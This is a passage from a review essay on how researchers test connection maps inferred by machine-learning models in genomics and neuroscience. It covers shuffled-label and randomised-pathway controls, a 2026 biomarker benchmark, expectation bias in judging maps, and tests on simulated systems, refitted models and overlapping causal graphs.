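To correct the scores, Esser-Skala and Fortelny put the real and shuffled scores on the same scale, averaged them over the copies and subtracted the shuffled average from the real one. The corrected score was strongly positive for AR, the gene for the androgen receptor, and stayed positive for MDM4. It was negative for TP53, so on average that gene's importance was no greater with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

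Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that TP53's original score came from biases in the network, but they may be discounting the gene too much. If frequently altered genes score highly with shuffled labels, the correction lowers TP53's score partly because TP53 is altered in many tumours, which is a property of the tumours rather than the network. The negative score shows that P-NET's original ranking was poor evidence for TP53's role. It doesn't affect other evidence, such as the earlier work Elmarakeby and colleagues cite that links TP53 to metastatic prostate cancer.

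Esser-Skala and Fortelny support the correction partly by noting that the prominence of AR fits the published literature, which is the same kind of check that their study calls into question. They also compared cancers, which gave them evidence more independent of the literature. They trained P-NET to predict metastasis separately in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, using a dataset with 717 to 1,668 samples of each. The original importance scores were similar in all four, with correlations between pairs of cancers from 0.55 to 0.83. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47.

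The high correlations before correction are a serious problem for anyone who interprets such scores as the biology of a particular cancer. The correlations fell after correction, as expected if it removed a shared bias, but they would also fall if it removed real similarities, since different cancers share some important genes. Distinguishing these explanations would require simulated cancers in which researchers chose in advance which genes matter in all of them and which matter in only one.

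### Randomised pathways

The controls so far keep the database's connections and change the data. Researchers can also keep the data and scramble the connections, which tests whether the biological knowledge contributes anything. Elmarakeby and colleagues found that P-NET did better than a fully connected network with the same number of weights, especially with 500 patients or fewer. But the two networks differ in their whole layout, so this comparison can't show whether the biological knowledge helped. A fairer comparison would use a network with the same layout as P-NET but the wrong pathways.

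In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) compared P-NET's real connections with random ones. They made the random connections by shuffling P-NET's masks while keeping the number of connections the same, then trained 30 networks of each kind. The networks with random connections predicted significantly worse, and they concluded that the biological information was important to P-NET's accuracy.

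Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including P-NET, in *Sparsity is All You Need* and reached a different conclusion. They replaced each model's pathway information with random connections and trained the original and randomized versions on 20 random divisions of the data. In models that connect genes to pathways, each pathway kept the same number of genes. No model did significantly better with the real pathways, and three did significantly better with random ones. The table shows these three and three others. The C-index, which measures how well a model predicts survival, is roughly the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order.

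| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 | Yes |
| DeepKEGG | AUROC | 0.892 | 0.897 | Yes |
| PathDNN | Share of variance explained | 0.801 | 0.806 | Yes |
| P-NET | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 | No |
| PINNet | AUROC | 0.974 | 0.974 | No |
| PASNet | AUROC | 0.600 | 0.608 | No |

The three wins for random pathways are too small to matter in practice, and DeepKEGG's came mainly from one of six cancers. More importantly, real pathways brought no clear benefit anywhere. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that these models benefit from having few connections, whichever ones they are. That is plausible when data are scarce, because a model with fewer weights is less able to memorise its training data. P-NET, for example, has 27,687 input features but data from only about 1,000 patients.

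The two results for P-NET conflict less than the conclusions do. Pedersen and colleagues tested all their copies on the same 102 patients, so their result shows that the difference does not depend on the starting weights, but the difference might not hold for other patients. Caranzano and colleagues varied the patients, which makes their result more general but also noisier. P-NET's score varied by about 0.02 from one division of the data to the next, enough to hide a small advantage. All three of their random versions, which scrambled the links from genes to pathways, the links between pathways, or both, scored slightly below the real one, so real pathways may help P-NET a little.

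Caranzano and colleagues also tested whether random pathways make a model worse at finding relevant genes. According to the GeDiPNet database, 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 highest-scoring features were related to tumours, compared with 20 when the pathways were random. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes stood out significantly with both real and random pathways. If a pathway-based network finds known disease genes, that is therefore poor evidence that the pathways helped it find them. It may not even be good evidence that the network can identify relevant genes, because such genes may be common among the inputs. If a fifth of DeepKEGG's features were tumour-related according to GeDiPNet, 100 features chosen at random would include about 20 of them.

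However, the two versions did not produce the same lists. The rank correlation between them was 0.56 for the model BINN and 0.40 for PASNet, which Caranzano and colleagues describe as moderate to strong. With a correlation of 0.40, the top-ranked genes can still be very different. It is hard to attribute these differences to the pathways without knowing how well two copies with the same real pathways agree, and the experiments on P-NET and DTox suggest that such copies can differ considerably.

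These comparisons cover the input genes but not the named pathway units, which are the main attraction of such networks. Caranzano and colleagues left out PathCNN, whose important features are whole pathways, because a pathway with random genes no longer corresponds to its name. But the same mismatch would make a randomised network a useful null model. Its top-ranked pathway names are arbitrary, so the share an expert finds plausible would show how often pathway names look convincing by chance. The expert would have to judge the real and random lists without knowing which was which.

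### The 2026 biomarker benchmark

A large comparison published in May 2026 seems to favour methods that use pathways. In *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 methods find biomarkers, here genes that help to predict a patient's survival or response to a drug. They checked the results against genes with strong clinical evidence, taken from three databases. DeePathNet and DeepKEGG, which both combine pathways with a transformer, performed best overall.

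The table covers the three survival tasks, each with 30 runs on different combinations of data and patients. It shows how many of the 90 runs placed at least one known biomarker in the top 10 or top 100 genes.

| Method | Uses pathways | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeePathNet | Yes | 44 | 83 |
| DeepKEGG | Yes | 42 | 71 |
| Pathformer | Yes | 21 | 35 |
| P-NET | Yes | 0 | 3 |
| MOGLAM | No | 30 | 32 |
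| DIABLO | No | 30 | 34 |
| Stabl | No | 18 | 54 |

Li and colleagues also measured stability, or how similar a method's gene rankings were when it was trained on different subsets of patients. DeePathNet and DeepKEGG did well on this too, but Li and colleagues rate MOGLAM, which uses no pathways, as the most stable. They list biological knowledge as one of four characteristics that distinguish the successful methods, along with the way a method scores genes, its ability to relate distant features to each other, and regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting noise.

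None of the 20 methods used randomised pathways, so the benchmark can't separate the contribution of the pathways from that of the other three features. DeePathNet and DeepKEGG have all four features. P-NET also uses pathways and, like DeepKEGG, scores genes with DeepLIFT, but it came close to last. Li and colleagues attribute this to its sparse connections, which limit communication between pathways. If they are right, the design of the network mattered a great deal.

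Pathways could also help a method simply by shortening the list of genes it ranks. Li and colleagues could not score DeePathNet on the two drug-response tasks because its set of genes did not include the biomarkers, so it evidently ranks only the genes its builders supplied. Suppose one method ranks 20,000 genes and another ranks 2,000 well-studied ones, and both lists include the 14 known biomarkers for breast cancer survival. Random rankings would put at least one biomarker in the top 100 about 7% of the time for the first method and 51% for the second. The counts in the table do not adjust for the length of the list, though some of the benchmark's other measures do.

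DeepKEGG appears in both studies, and the results are compatible. It can be one of the best available tools for finding known biomarkers and still work about as well with random pathways, if its strength comes from the rest of its design. The studies used different tasks, though, so the result from Caranzano and colleagues may not apply to the benchmark. Researchers could test this by rerunning DeepKEGG and DeePathNet on Li and colleagues' data with the same genes assigned to random pathways. If the random versions found as many biomarkers, the real pathways would not explain the methods' success. Finding clearly fewer would be much better evidence for the value of pathway knowledge than the current ranking.

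## How expectations shape what researchers see in a map

Researchers usually know what their field expects when they decide which version of a connection map to report, which edges to highlight and whether those edges make sense. This knowledge can help them spot errors, but it can also lead them to find a map convincing no matter what it contains.

### When agreement is evidence

Call a model "right" if it has learned the real connections. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right once its map has matched expectations:

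P(right | match) = P(right) × P(match | right) / [P(right) × P(match | right) + P(wrong) × P(match | wrong)]

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is right, and a right model would match expectations 90% of the time. If a wrong model would match 60% of the time, a match raises the probability that the model is right to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. If a wrong model would match only 10% of the time, the same match raises it to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

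A mismatch should lower the belief that the model is right, to about 0.10 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. But researchers can often explain a mismatch away, such as by calling the unexpected edges discoveries. Suppose a wrong model matches 10% of the time, and the researcher finds a favourable explanation for half of all mismatches. A right model then seems to succeed 95% of the time and a wrong one 55%, so an apparent success should raise the belief from 0.3 to only 0.43. If the researcher could explain away every mismatch, the belief should stay at 0.3.

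### Picking the best of many maps

Expectations can also influence which map a researcher reports. Each of Geneformer's 324 attention heads provides its own map. Suppose none of these maps contains information about the real connections, and their AUROCs vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Any one head would have about a 1 in 400 chance of reaching 0.64, but the best of 324 independent heads would typically score about that high. Anyone who saw only that head might think it specializes in gene regulation. Running many tests also produced the dead salmon's apparent brain activity.

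The size of the effect depends on how many edges the reference records. If n recorded edges fall independently at random in a long ranking, the standard deviation of the AUROC is about 1/√(12n), so a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to about 33 edges. The comparison for K562 cells has 175 edges, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the best of 324 heads would score about 0.56 by chance. Real scores vary more than this because many recorded edges share a regulator.

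Heads in the same model are not independent either, since they process the same cells and often build on the same earlier layers. If all the heads share half of the variance in their chance scores, the typical best score falls from 0.64 to about 0.60. If the heads were identical, picking the best one would not raise the score at all. Ten high-scoring heads may therefore reflect a single coincidence. Researchers can account for this dependence by rewiring the reference many times, finding the best head's score against each rewired version, and comparing those scores with the best score against the real reference.

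Geneformer's real heads had an average agreement of 0.58 with TRRUST, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and Kendiukhov reports scores of 0.70 to 0.75 for the top five. Those top scores are too high to be explained by the luck described above. But the highest of 324 draws from a bell curve with the same average and spread would typically be about 0.78, so the scores don't show that the top heads are a separate group of specialists. Kendiukhov's main test avoided the selection problem by using a layer chosen in advance on other data.

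A researcher can also choose among layers, ways of averaging, thresholds and references. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such choices can lead researchers to cherry-pick, even unintentionally. They compare visually inspecting results to taking a Rorschach test. This selection can be hard to notice, because a researcher who stops at the first result that looks right may have run only one or two analyses.

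### Distant links in a traffic model

Cai and colleagues treated their traffic model's disagreement with a graph based on road distance as a strength. They compared the graph with the model's learned edge weights, showing 50 of the dataset's 307 sensors and one of the model's nine layers. Some distant pairs had high weights, including sensors 0 and 36, 8 and 35, and 34 and 44. Traffic followed similar patterns at both sensors in each of these pairs, and Cai and colleagues concluded that the model had captured connections that a distance-based graph would struggle to represent.

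Their forecasting results support part of this reading. When they replaced the learned weights with the distance graph, the squared error for forecasts up to eight hours ahead rose from 0.112 to 0.137. But this compares whole tables, not the three highlighted pairs. A random table might also have done better than the distance graph, since Zügner and colleagues found that random edges worked as well as learned ones in another traffic model. The similar traffic patterns are also weak evidence, because many busy roads have morning and evening peaks, and 50 sensors give 1,225 pairs to pick examples from.

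The reading would have been doubtful if distant pairs with low weights had shown equally similar traffic, or if deleting the three highlighted edges had left the forecasts unchanged. Cai and colleagues could have presented agreement with the road graph as a success too, so it would not have counted against the model.

### Synapse-like weights in a hippocampus model

Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, fitted a separate model to each of 1,485 neurons recorded in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track. Each model predicts whether its neuron is active from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity at the same moment. The fitting procedure adds the most informative input at each step and stops when the model can also predict how often its neuron is active together with each of the remaining neurons. The median neuron needed 214 inputs, or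 14% of the population, and the models typically explained over 90% of a neuron's variability.

The weights share four features with synapses. They are sparse, a few are far stronger than the rest, positive and negative weights are about equally common, and the weight from one neuron to another differs from the weight in the opposite direction. Lynn warns against equating the weights with synapses, because the weights can also reflect unrecorded neurons or signals that do not pass through synapses. The paper's abstract mentions the resemblance but leaves out this warning.

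The warning matters because none of the four features depends on which particular neurons are connected. Shuffling the neurons' names would misplace nearly every connection but leave all four features intact. The procedure also makes two of these features more likely. It stops adding inputs once the model is good enough, which helps keep the weights sparse, and it chooses each neuron's inputs separately, so A can be an input to B without B being an input to A.

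Dense or symmetric weights would have counted against the resemblance. A stricter test would apply the procedure to simulated neurons that respond to the animal's position but have no connections with each other. If the learned weights had the same four features, the resemblance would not be evidence of synapses. Another test is whether each neuron's outgoing weights share a sign, since most real neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them. If most neurons had outgoing weights of mixed sign, it would be hard to read the weights as synapses.

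### A textbook's structure in a language model

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) mapped concepts inside a language model, using features found by sparse autoencoders. They ran a biology textbook through the model and linked features that were often active in the same sentences. They then assigned each feature to the chapter where it mainly appeared, and found that links between features from the same chapter made up 87% of the total link weight. They describe this kind of agreement as an external test of whether the map captures how the model organises biology.

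However, the chapters had already influenced the choice of features. Winnicki and colleagues favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book, and the automated step that made the final selection had access to chapter titles. They disclose this and say they did not use chapter labels to arrange the graph. But the selection could produce much of the result by itself. Suppose a book has 20 chapters of 500 sentences, and each feature is active in 90 sentences of its main chapter and 10 elsewhere. Even if the features are otherwise unrelated, two from the same chapter will both be active in about 16 sentences, and two from different chapters in about 0.2.

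The agreement may also come from the text itself. Words such as "lung" and "trachea" occur together in a chapter on breathing, so a graph of words instead of features would probably reflect the chapters too. If that graph matched the chapters equally well, the result would show little about the language model. The same would be true if the match disappeared when the researchers chose features without using the chapters. The 87% is hard to interpret without these comparisons. By another measure in the paper, features from the same chapter were on average only 17% closer together in the graph than features from different chapters.

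### Experiments with experts

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people trust a model more when an explanation fits their knowledge or when it describes the model correctly. They recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants classified an image, saw an explanation of a model's prediction for it, and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image. It also came with a score for how faithfully it described the model, which was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The models and explanations were fictional, so the researchers could vary the two properties separately.

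One task was to tell apart two lung conditions on chest x-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do. Another was to tell male monarch butterflies from females, which the researchers taught only to the students. The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised the average rating. Asterisks mark results that Han and colleagues considered significant after correcting for 36 tests.

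| Change in the explanation | Doctors, x-rays | Taught students, butterflies | Untaught doctors, butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high faithfulness | 1.81* | 1.50* | −0.10 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low faithfulness | 1.11* | 1.05* | 0.25 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, relevant region | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, irrelevant region | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.80* |

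A doctor has good reason to reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of an x-ray, so the largest effect, 1.81 points, is not in itself a sign of bias. The 1.11-point effect, for explanations with very low faithfulness, is more worrying. Such explanations reveal almost nothing about the model, so the regions they highlight should hardly have affected the ratings.

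The doctors may not have ignored faithfulness completely. When the region was relevant, high faithfulness raised their ratings by 0.82 points (p = 0.0026), which narrowly misses the corrected threshold of 0.0014. (The paper prints this threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is 0.0014, and the asterisks fit that value.)

The butterfly results suggest that the pattern comes from knowing the subject, not from being a doctor. In this third task, the researchers taught both groups to distinguish monarchs from a similar species, and both then relied heavily on the highlighted region, with effects of 0.95 to 1.63 points. The study was small, though, and each combination of region and faithfulness appeared with only one image per task, so differences between the images could have affected the ratings. Participants had also only just learned what the faithfulness score meant, so giving it little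 weight was not necessarily a sign of bias.

Other experiments have studied how experts respond to a model's predictions. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's mistaken one, the more the expert tended to follow it. They also describe an earlier study of doctors who judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong answer when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors.

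Explanations can also change what people believe about the world. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran an investment game with 607 laypeople and asked 153 real-estate experts to estimate apartment prices. Some participants saw how much each input, such as a balcony, had contributed to an AI's prediction. The explanations changed these participants' beliefs about which inputs mattered, but confirmation bias affected the changes, so misconceptions could persist or accumulate. Someone reading a connection map is in a similar position, because they may also draw conclusions from it about how the world works.

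Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine, can push experts away from their prior beliefs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An expert who knows that a map came from a successful model may therefore accept it even if it looks odd.

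### Fixed plans and blinded judges

Researchers can reduce selection by writing down their analysis plan before comparing any map with the reference. They should specify the layer, how heads are combined, the threshold, the reference and the score. They should also list specific edges they expect to confirm in new experiments, and define what result would count as a failure. If they need data to make these choices, they can use half of the regulators to choose a layer and the other half to score it.

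Fixing a plan in advance prevents researchers from changing the test after seeing the result, but it does not make an easy test harder. Lynn could have predicted all four features of the hippocampus weights in advance, and those features would still not have shown which neurons are connected. Researchers still need to estimate how often a wrong model would pass.

Blinded judging can provide that estimate. Researchers mix the real map with null maps, such as maps from networks with random weights, and ask experts which are consistent with known biology. If the experts accept 12 of 20 null maps, P(match | wrong) is about 0.6, and their approval of the real map is weak evidence that it is correct. If they accept 2 of 20, the estimate is about 0.1, although with so few maps the true rate could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.32. The null maps should have the same format, number of edges and hubs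 as the real one, or experts may recognise the real map by its appearance.

Null maps of this kind represent models that have learned nothing, but a model can also be wrong because it has learned only which genes are active together. The mix should therefore include maps made from plain correlations. For studies in which people use explanations to predict a model's behaviour, *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) similarly recommends including poor models that don't behave as people expect, so that participants cannot succeed by relying on their prior beliefs.

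Researchers should also report predictions that fail. Suppose a paper reports that experiments confirmed eight edges from a map, and that 10% of randomly chosen pairs would pass the same experiments. If the researchers tested 40 edges, they would expect four confirmations by chance, and eight or more would occur only about 4% of the time. If they tested 80, they would expect eight by chance. Dhawan's study of the fly model is a good example because it reports that its prediction about the known motion pathway failed.

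### The case for doubting implausible maps

Domain knowledge is legitimate evidence, and an implausible map deserves more doubt than a plausible one. Suppose a map's support for an edge multiplies the odds that the edge is real by 20. An edge that had a 10% chance of being real now has a 69% chance, while one that had a 0.1% chance now has only a 2% chance. Implausible edges are also a reason to distrust the whole map if faulty programs produce them more often than working ones do.

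Some apparent bias may be consistent reasoning. *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (2013) discusses an experiment in which people with opposing views read one study that supported their position and one that contradicted it. Both groups became more confident in their views. The paper argues that this may have been consistent with what each group already believed about how informative the two studies were.

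Consistent reasoning can still lead people astray. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) analyses people who apply Bayes' rule but do not fully trust their source of information. On average, their beliefs tilt toward what they already favoured if the source is more accurate than they fear, and away from it if the source is less accurate than the alternative they have in mind.

Domain knowledge becomes misleading when researchers use it both to choose a map and to confirm it. If they discard maps until one agrees with known biology, that agreement cannot confirm the map. They can still use the knowledge to decide which edges to test and how much evidence to require. Morcos and Leavitt similarly consider intuition essential for generating hypotheses but insufficient for testing them.

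Checking only implausible maps for errors also means that errors in plausible maps go unnoticed. Suppose 20 of 100 analyses contain a programming error, and half of those 20 still produce a plausible map. Researchers who check only the implausible maps will miss these ten, which are the faulty maps other scientists are most likely to believe. Checking a random sample of the plausible maps just as thoroughly would give an estimate of how many are faulty.

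## Tests that work without knowing the true connections

Researchers can also test a map, or the method that produced it, without comparing it with their field's existing beliefs. They can try the method on a simulated system, check whether it recovers a fitted model's connections from data generated by that model, look for contradictions between maps of overlapping sets of items, or test the map's new predictions by experiment.

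### A simulated zebrafish

Magrans de Abril and colleagues describe testing on data from a simulated network with known connections as the first step in validating an inference method. Dubbeldam and colleagues used artificial tables to test attention maps in this way. In February 2026, Lueckmann and colleagues reported a similar test for neuroscience, using a detailed computer model of a larval zebrafish.

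The simulated fish swims in simulated water and, like a real larva, turns and swims along with drifting striped patterns. Its eyes send eight motion signals to a circuit of 36 units. Eight early units each receive one signal, 24 late units combine information from both eyes, and four command units control swimming and turning.

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded all 36 units every millisecond under four patterns of motion, collecting 400,000 samples. They trained models on three of the patterns and held back the fourth. Each model predicted the next 256 milliseconds, step by step, from the units' latest activity, the visual signals and whether the fish was making a swimming movement.

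The first test treated the true circuit as a candidate model. Its predictions were almost perfect when it received the visual signals. Without those signals, its predictions were worse than assuming that each unit would keep its last value, because activity in the circuit dies away without input. If a recording lacks important inputs, ranking models by accuracy can therefore put a trivial model above the correct one.

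Next, they searched automatically for better models. A language model wrote and revised up to 500 programs, and the search favoured those with the lowest error on new stretches of the three training patterns. The best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods. They also ran a second search on the same task, this time with information about the circuit's structure. The table compares the best model from each search.

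| Error | Without structural information | With structural information |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, three training patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Activity, held-out pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Recovery from a disturbance, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Activity ranges from 0 to 1, so the first model's error on the held-out pattern was 14% of the full range. This was thousands of times its error on the familiar patterns. To calculate the connectivity error, Lueckmann and colleagues computed each model's Jacobian with all 36 units at the same level, averaged it over 11 levels and subtracted the true circuit's Jacobian. The error is the square root of the sum of squared differences.

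In the true circuit, the late units respond to the early units and not to each other. The first model largely missed the input from the early units and made the late units depend on their own group's previous activity. This shortcut probably works because the circuit changes slowly. An early unit moves at most 1% of the way toward its new level in a millisecond, so the late units' previous values predict their next ones very well. A model that just copied every unit's last value would have 24 false self-connections with a strength of 1 among the late units, which alone would produce a connectivity error of about 4.9.

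The second model's connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller, partly because of information the researchers supplied. They provided a table showing which early units connect to which late ones, without signs or strengths. They also described the three stages, specified which visual signal drives each early unit and stated that the late units do not depend on their own past. These hints ruled out the first model's main mistake. The search itself recovered only which of the listed connections excite, which inhibit, and how strong they are relative to each other. Repeating the search with a rewired table would show whether incorrect connections lead to noticeably worse predictions. If they don't, good predictions can't confirm that the original table is correct.

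Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly by their predictions under new conditions. This test would have exposed the first model, but their results for the 50 best models from each search suggest that it isn't enough. In the search without structural information, the median error on the held-out pattern was 0.008, about 17 times lower than the first model's, but the median connectivity error was 7.58, not much better than the first model's 8.33. A typical model from that search therefore performed fairly well on the new pattern even though its connections were almost entirely wrong. In the search with structural information, the median error was 0.0003 on the held-out pattern and 0.34 for connectivity.

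The test was easier than studying a real brain in most respects, because the researchers recorded every unit without noise and knew all the inputs. They acknowledge that partial or noisy recordings need further work. A method that fails under these conditions deserves little trust on a real brain, although a wider range of visual patterns might have helped it. Success would be harder to generalise because, as Faller, Vankadara and colleagues note in *Self-Compatibility* (2024), simulations reflect their makers' preconceptions, for example about noise and the form of the relationships.

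Researchers can reduce this dependence by first trying their methods on systems that nobody designed as tests. Lueckmann and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and found that the methods can fail to recover its known logic. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes tuning a method on real problems that have reliable answers, and stating which family of problems they belong to. The main limitation of this approach is that it requires a related problem with reliable answers.

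### Recovering a model's own connections

Researchers can also turn their own fitted model into the simulated system:

1. Fit the model to the real data and record its connections.
2. Use the fitted model to generate artificial data.
3. Fit the model again, this time to the artificial data.
4. Compare the recovered connections with those from step 1.

If the two sets of connections differ greatly, this kind of data does not determine the connections, even if the model is exactly right. The test can therefore reveal the kind of ambiguity that Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues found in the motor cortex.

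Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, used this test on models of human, macaque and mouse brains. They modelled each brain region as a noisy oscillator, linked to other regions only where anatomical data show a connection. Fitting starts from the anatomical strengths and adjusts each link until the correlations between regions in the simulated activity roughly match those in a real brain scan.

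Earlier models of this type allowed only positive links, in which activity in one region raises activity in the other, but Luppi and colleagues also allowed negative ones. In the 100 people they studied, this raised the average correlation between the simulated and measured tables from 0.51 to 0.74, and about 25% of the links became negative. Many different sets of links might have fitted equally well, so the researchers generated artificial scans from each person's or animal's fitted model and tried to recover the model's links from those scans.

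For most individuals, the recovered links had a correlation of about 0.85 or more with the true ones. The recovered share of negative links was also close to the true share, with a correlation of about 0.95 across individuals. Luppi and colleagues also generated data from a model with only positive links. About 30% of the correlations in these data were negative, but the refitted model contained no negative links, although they were allowed. This is good evidence that the procedure does not simply turn negative correlations into negative links.

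The score of 0.85 is less impressive for macaques and mice than for humans, because both rounds of fitting start from the same anatomical strengths. In macaques and mice, the links fitted to real scans had a correlation of about 0.8 with those strengths, so a second fit that changed nothing would have scored about 0.8. In humans that correlation was 0.57, so the procedure had to recover much more. Starting the second fit from shuffled strengths would show how much the artificial data contribute on their own.

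Luppi and colleagues conclude that the negative links they found in real brains are likely to reflect true competitive interactions. Their test can't establish this, because they generated the artificial data from the same type of model that they then fitted. Suppose A drives both B and C, as in the three-item example at the start, but a researcher records only B and C and fits a model in which B drives C. The fitted link has a strength of 0.5. In artificial data generated from this model, B does drive C with a strength of 0.5, so refitting recovers the link perfectly, even though B doesn't drive C in the original system.

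Qian and colleagues' model of a chain-like memory circuit contains false feedback. Refitting could also appear to confirm this feedback, because the data would be generated from the model, which has feedback.

In brain scans, the measurement itself can introduce errors. Luppi and colleagues warn that a negative link need not mean that neurons inhibit each other, since signal delays or differences in blood flow could also produce one. A stricter test would generate data from a model that includes these effects but has no negative links, then fit the simpler model that leaves the effects out. If the fitted model had negative links, researchers would know that these effects can produce them.

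Repeating the fit on new data has the same limitation. When Luppi and colleagues fitted the model separately to the two halves of each scan, the two sets of links had average correlations above 0.75 in macaques and above 0.80 in humans and mice. The links are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise, but both fits would share any error that comes from the model or the scanner.

### Contradictions between overlapping maps

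Causal discovery algorithms take measurements of several variables and produce a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Faller and colleagues test these algorithms without knowing the true connections, by running the same algorithm on overlapping sets of variables and checking whether the resulting graphs could all describe the same system. If they could not, at least one graph is wrong.

A numerical version of their introductory example has four genes:

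A = D + noise
B = A − D + C + noise

Gene D activates A, and A activates B. D also represses B directly, exactly enough to cancel its effect through A. B and D are therefore unrelated in the data, although D affects B by two routes. C affects B independently of the others.

A widely used algorithm called PC orients some arrows by a rule. If two items are unrelated but both are related to a third, the arrows must point toward the third, because a shared cause or a chain would normally make the first two related. Given A, B and C, the algorithm finds that A and C are unrelated but both related to B, so it draws A → B ← C. Given A, B and D, it finds that B and D are unrelated but both related to A, so it draws B → A ← D.

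The first graph has A affecting B, and the second has B affecting A. The second is wrong because the algorithm assumes that effects never cancel exactly. Leaving out items exposes the error, but collecting more samples or testing the graph on held-out samples would not, because B and D really are unrelated in the data.

Faller and colleagues turned this idea into two scores, both of which are 0 when there are no contradictions. One is the share of pairs for which the graphs disagree about the effect of one item on the other, counting only pairs where at least one graph makes a testable claim. To compute the other, they remove items from the full graph to match each smaller set, count the edges that differ from the algorithm's graph of that set, and average the counts. Removing an item D leaves an arrow from A to B if A affects B through D, or a mark for a hidden common cause if D affects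 both.

Tests of the scores on simulated systems with ten measured variables compared the graph of all ten with graphs of 40 random sets of five. RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, produced many contradictions even though the data met its assumptions, so the contradictions must have come from the limited number of samples. Across 100 datasets, graphs with more contradictory effects tended to have more wrong connections, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of connections.

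The scores also helped choose between algorithms or their settings, though not always. The table shows how often the option with fewer contradictions had fewer or more wrong edges than the alternative. The remaining cases were ties. FCI, like RCD, allows for hidden causes, while PC and GES do not.

| Choice | Contradictory effects: fewer / more wrong edges | Differing edges: fewer / more wrong edges |
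|---|---|---|
| Two settings of RCD | 68% / 28% | 69% / 27% |
| Two settings of FCI | 62% / 24% | 68% / 18% |
| Two settings of PC | Not reported | 58% / 27% |
| PC or GES | 28% / 40% | 43% / 25% |

The poor result for contradictory effects in the last row probably comes from the test itself. PC and GES assume that the data include every common cause, and leaving items out breaks this assumption. Their results on the smaller sets can then contradict each other even if their result on the full set was correct.

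An algorithm can also avoid contradictions by producing graphs that imply very little. On a dataset of signalling proteins in cells, RCD had a perfect score for contradictory effects, but its graph was further from the reference than those of the three alternatives. Faller and colleagues suspect that the full graph was too vague to imply any particular effect. The score for differing edges did reveal a problem with RCD's graphs.

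They also describe a deliberately useless algorithm that ranks the items by some simple property, draws an arrow from each item to every later one and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other. A program that drew a hidden common cause between every two correlated genes would also never produce contradictory graphs, because the correlation between two genes does not depend on which others are in the table. A map that reflects only correlation could therefore pass the test perfectly.

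For these reasons, Faller and colleagues present the test as a way to refute an algorithm's output, not to confirm it. They do not guarantee that a graph with a good score is accurate, and they give no threshold for rejecting a graph. Contradictions do not prove that the full graph is wrong either, since the errors may be in the smaller graphs.

*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) extended the approach to lists of claims about pairs, which are closer to a connection map. Suppose that items 1, 2 and 3 all correlate with each other at 0.5, and someone claims that 1 affects 2, 1 affects 3 and 2 affects 3, each with a total strength of 0.5. Each claimed effect fully explains the correlation for its own pair. But item 1 also drives both 2 and 3, which raises their expected correlation by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.625. The claims would fit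 the data only if a hidden cause canceled exactly this excess.

Such a coincidence is possible but implausible. Jahn and Janzing therefore compare how much correlation the claims leave unexplained pair by pair with how much they leave unexplained when combined into one model. They square and sum the unexplained amounts in each case, then subtract the combined model's total from the pairwise total. The example scores 0 − 0.125², or about −0.016. A negative score counts against the claims, while a positive one is inconclusive.

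Many of the language models tested had negative scores for their claims about seven national statistics, including literacy, income and life expectancy. But randomly chosen effects had a positive score on average, so a positive score proves little.

Both papers assume that causes never form a loop, so A cannot affect B if B affects A. This makes their tests less useful for gene networks and brains, where feedback is common.

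### New predictions and experiments

To find out whether a particular edge exists in the real system, researchers have to change one item and measure the other. *Artificial Intelligence for Plant Gene Regulatory Networks*, a review, notes that even advanced models do not show whether disturbing a regulator changes its target. It recommends using models to shorten the list of candidates and experiments to decide among them. Switching off connections inside a model, as Dhawan did with the fly model, cannot replace these experiments.

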